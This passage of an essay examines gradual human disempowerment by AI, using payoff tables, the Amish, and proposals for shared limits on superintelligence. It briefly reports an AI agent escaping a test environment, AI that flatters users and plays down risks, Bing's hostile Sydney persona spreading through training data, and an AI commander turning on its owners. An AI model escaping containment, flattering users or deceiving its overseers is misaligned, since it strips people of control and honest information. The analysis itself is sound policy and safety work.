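The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas need people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. If AI systems could write, read and spread ideas among themselves, a belief that was terrible for people could survive. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and people could later bring out similar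 behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, and it was very different from an ideology that no longer needs human believers. The argument about states has more historical evidence to draw on, though the record of foreign aid suggests that governments that don't need their taxpayers' money vary a great deal.

People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Suppose they now direct 90 of every 100 units the economy produces. If the economy grows a hundredfold and the amount they direct triples, they would direct 270 units out of 10,000, or 2.7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI systems, or the companies running them, outbid people for things that don't grow with the economy, such as land.

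### Why each step can make sense

Suppose a country has 100 employers, and each would gain 5 units by replacing its staff with AI. Each replacement also slightly weakens citizens' influence over their government, doing 8 units of harm spread evenly over all 100 employers. An employer that replaces its staff gains 5 units and bears only 0.08 units of the harm it causes. But if all 100 do it, each gains 5 units and loses 8.

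If each replacement did only 4 units of harm, everyone would be better off, and stopping the replacements would be a mistake. Nobody has measured how much harm a replacement actually does. The harm may also build up unevenly, since a general strike might still work when AI does half the jobs but fail completely when it does nine-tenths.

Other pressures also favor adopting AI. Employers pay taxes on human staff and have to follow safety and minimum-wage laws, while few such rules apply to AI. Young people may not train for jobs they expect AI to take, and employers would then have to use AI because they couldn't find trained workers. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are faster but their work reflects human values less well, those values could lose influence while people still have jobs.

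Fixing one system can also weaken another. The AI-paid income would replace people's lost wages, but if the state distributed it, citizens would depend on the state for everything while the state needed little from them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they read.

### Do people need to be needed?

The first premise is that today's institutions serve people fairly well. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what follows if they don't. People would have less to lose, but they would also be worse at noticing the problem and acting together to fix it. So this objection complicates the argument but doesn't reduce the danger.

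*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises a more damaging objection to the second premise. People who are no longer needed as workers can still be in charge as owners. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to the people who own the companies and machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to what it costs to run the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also still decide which films and books sell.

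This works for people who own assets. The notes acknowledge that economic power would become much more concentrated. Their guess is that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than aligned AI leaving everyone powerless. A cleaner with no savings might not care much whether she had lost her influence to machines or to a few hundred shareholders, but the difference affects the remedy, because spreading ownership would help if shareholders held the power.

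### Whether aligned AI would protect people

The notes also question the third and fourth premises. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems were aligned and truthful, the systems would warn these people that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. The notes further argue that people should let well-aligned AI make many decisions, because it would decide better than they would.

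One reply is that a clear warning may not be enough. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares the situation to climate change, where governments have done too little even though scientists have described the dangers in detail. The comparison is imperfect because cutting emissions requires action from nearly 200 countries and billions of people. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them.

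Personal AI systems might also be very unequal. A man who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human and he sometimes outwits them. If the company could buy a thousand times as much computing power as he could, his AI might lose every time, even if it were completely loyal to him.

Gradual disempowerment also seems to need AI that is loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to look after people's interests. According to the notes, this probably couldn't last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. That is a good objection if people want better-aligned AI. But the notes also describe a scenario in which the argument survives. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, companies sell it to them, and most people ignore the studies showing that their AI misleads them. Researchers would then know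 how to make truthful AI, but few people would use it.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance when they describe how each loss leads to further losses. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. People may even act before the technology arrives, because they expect it. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity".

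This challenges the third premise and the claim that the loss would be worldwide and permanent. How much it weakens them depends on who wins. The loom-breakers lost, and the British government used troops against them. The writers did better, but studios still needed them. If AI makes workers unnecessary and makes the police more effective, resistance could come too late. Jedlička doesn't claim resistance would succeed, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend them. Differences between countries help only if the slower ones can survive the competition.

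The claim that the loss is permanent needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the process into stages, from the transfer of authority to the loss of any realistic way to get it back, and point out that evidence for one stage doesn't establish the others. People are delegating more to AI, but that alone is weak evidence that they couldn't stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI, as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane.

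Given these objections, it seems unlikely that everyone would lose their influence to well-aligned AI. It is much more plausible that most people would lose theirs to a small group of owners and officials. Dealing with such problems as they appear, as the notes suggest, would be sensible if people kept their bargaining power in the meantime. But they would be losing that power, so it would be safer to protect it early.

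### Two rivals who would both rather refuse

A country may accept a capability even when it sees the danger. Suppose a company offers two rival countries, A and B, an AI that would command their armed forces much faster than any general. The table scores each outcome out of 10, with A's score first.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A accepts | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

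If B refuses, A gets 10 by accepting and 8 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 4 by accepting and 1 by refusing. So A accepts regardless of what it expects B to do, and B does the same. Each ends up with 4, but each would have had 8 if both had refused.

A treaty could change this by penalizing any country that breaks it. If the penalty for accepting were more than 3 points, each country would do better by refusing, whatever the other did. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 6 points.

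The countries might also manage to refuse together without a penalty, because they have to deal with each other every year. Suppose each refuses until the other accepts, and then accepts for ever. A country that cheats gains 2 points this year and loses 4 in every later year, so cheating brings no overall gain as long as each year matters at least a third as much as the one before. The prediction in the notes on Kulveit's paper that leaders could cooperate rests on this kind of reasoning. The reasoning fails if one year's lead is enough to win a war, since there may be no later years in which to punish the cheat.

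*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) describes a way to keep any lead small. Everyone gets a personal AI. Developers then build a slightly better one, still too weak to defeat all the older ones combined, and give that to everyone too. A company that kept the new model for itself would risk a fight it couldn't win. Dickens puts the chance of this working at perhaps 1% to 10%, and would rather pause AI development. To keep progress that slow, countries would still need a binding treaty, monitoring of computer chips, and some way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules.

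The rivals' choices also depend on how dangerous they think the gift is. If both think the AI commander has a one in three chance of turning on the country that accepts it and leaving that country with nothing, A's expected score for accepting alone falls from 10 to 6.7, which is less than the 8 it gets if both refuse. Each country would then refuse as long as it trusted the other to refuse. Good evidence of danger can therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, and publishing that evidence may help more than negotiating.

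Many gifts don't create this problem. If B cures its dementia patients, A loses nothing, and neither country has a reason to want the other to refuse.

### When one acceptance is enough

Some gifts, such as the robots that spread by themselves, affect everyone even if only one actor accepts them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects them all, and each judges its value with some error. The first to act will usually be the one who most overestimates that value. The group will therefore take harmful steps more often than its typical member would.

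If ten countries each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a harmful gift, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring this down to 10%, each country would have to cut its own chance to about 1%. Even then, if the offer were repeated every year, the chance that at least one country accepted within a decade would be 63%.

These figures assume that the countries make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same AI, they would tend to be wrong together, like the ten copies in the coup example, and the chance would be close to 10%.

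Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each actor should weigh the others' views, for example by acting only if most of them agree. If at least six of the ten countries had to be in favour, the chance of accepting the harmful gift would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

A veto creates the opposite risk, that a good gift will be refused. Suppose the gift is a good cure, each of ten countries has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and any one of them can block it for all. The cure then has a 65% chance of being blocked. A majority rule would block it less than 1% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore makes sense only when wrongly accepting a gift would be far worse than wrongly refusing it.

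### Refusing for people who would die

The people who decide whether to accept a gift may not be the ones who need it. In 2002 nearly three million Zambians were short of food, and the government turned down American maize because some of it was genetically modified. It said it was worried about people's health and about losing exports to Europe if farmers planted the grain. Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Malawi had similar worries, but accepted the maize on condition that it be milled first. Milling kept farmers from planting the grain, which dealt with the risk to exports, and people still got the food.

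The law on refusals within families is fairly settled. An adult may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, even if she dies as a result, but courts in many countries won't let her refuse one for her child. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1944 that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but not to make martyrs of their children.

A government has more authority than that over its citizens when they could harm each other. It may forbid people to use robots that would spread to their neighbours, even if some of those people will die without them. The dementia pill affects almost nobody except those who take it. If 60% of voters wanted to ban it because longer lives would upset pensions and inheritance, they would be asking patients to die to spare everyone else an inconvenience, and winning the vote wouldn't give them the right to do that.

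Gradual disempowerment falls between these cases, since each acceptance does a small harm to everyone. But the harms differ greatly. A patient who takes a pill removes hardly any influence from anybody, while an army that no longer needs soldiers removes one of the main checks on a government. People worried about the total harm should therefore refuse the gifts that remove the most influence for the least benefit. AI that replaces people in armies, police forces and courts would be among the first gifts to refuse, and cures among the last.

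### How the Amish choose

The Amish are the best-known example of people who refuse technologies as a group. Their population in North America has grown from fewer than 10,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today. They live in church districts of a few dozen families, and the members of each district agree on its rules, so one district may allow a technology that its neighbour forbids.

The Amish don't refuse everything new. They ask what a technology would do to the community, and often let members use things they may not own. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) how the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes around 1910, partly because people who could phone each other had less reason to visit. Later they let several families share a phone in a shed. Most Amish won't own a car but will pay a driver. Many reject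 electricity from the public grid and run their workshop tools on compressed air. Districts sometimes let a few members try something and forbid it later if the results are bad for the community.

The Amish are evidence against the claim that competition drives out everyone who resists. They have given up a great deal of efficiency, yet their population keeps growing because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church. But they haven't escaped competition completely. Land around Lancaster became so expensive that many families left farming for carpentry and other small businesses.

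But the Amish depend on the society around them. Other Americans buy their furniture, build their engines and train the surgeons who operate on them. The Amish won't fight in wars, so other people defend them. They also need the country's permission to live as they do. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which state law would have forbidden. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

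A group of people who refused AI could live like this if the society around them were rich and tolerant. They would still be at that society's mercy, much as Sparrow thinks people would be at the mercy of a friendly superintelligence. Humanity as a whole couldn't live this way, because it would have no outside society to supply the surgeons. If everyone refused, everyone would go without whatever only the AI could provide.

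### Proposals for shared limits

AI companies have begun to discuss refusing together. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says one reason for such limits is to preserve humanity's control over its own future. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because OpenAI believes that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

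Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, so if enough people accepted the memory implant, companies might be allowed to build stronger AI. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is the problem in the table, and OpenAI argues for shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

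The proposal leaves out most of what would make such rules work. According to Constantin, it doesn't give the first limit, say who would check that companies kept to it, or say what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does suggest a way to measure progress, which rivals would need before they could agree on a limit.

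The measure is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. On average, a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures.

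Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A company that reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable.

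Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a cap would achieve. Ivanov found that among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still got better over time, about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, progress that now takes one year would take about two under a cap, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. A cap would slow companies less if it led them to put more effort into the later stages of training.

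A limit also needs inspectors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators from several organisations much the same access as the company's own risk assessors, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. This would be better than trusting each company's word. But a company that invites inspectors in may also be able to send them away, and it is most likely to do so when they have found something serious.

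Only governments can impose inspectors and penalties on companies that don't want them. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States and China both belong to it. But its agreements are usually not binding, and a compact without penalties would not change the scores in the table.

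A cap would also delay some cures. If it delayed the dementia pill in the earlier example by one year, another 100,000 people would die of the disease. Avoiding a catastrophe could still justify the delay, but those deaths are a reason to let companies keep building narrower medical systems while the cap applies to general ones.

None of these limits would do much about gradual disempowerment, because an AI only has to do the job a little better or more cheaply to replace a clerk or a police officer, and any cap set above human ability would allow that. To slow the process, countries would have to limit how people use AI as well as how capable it is, for example by agreeing that only people may command soldiers. They would also have to know how far the process had gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.
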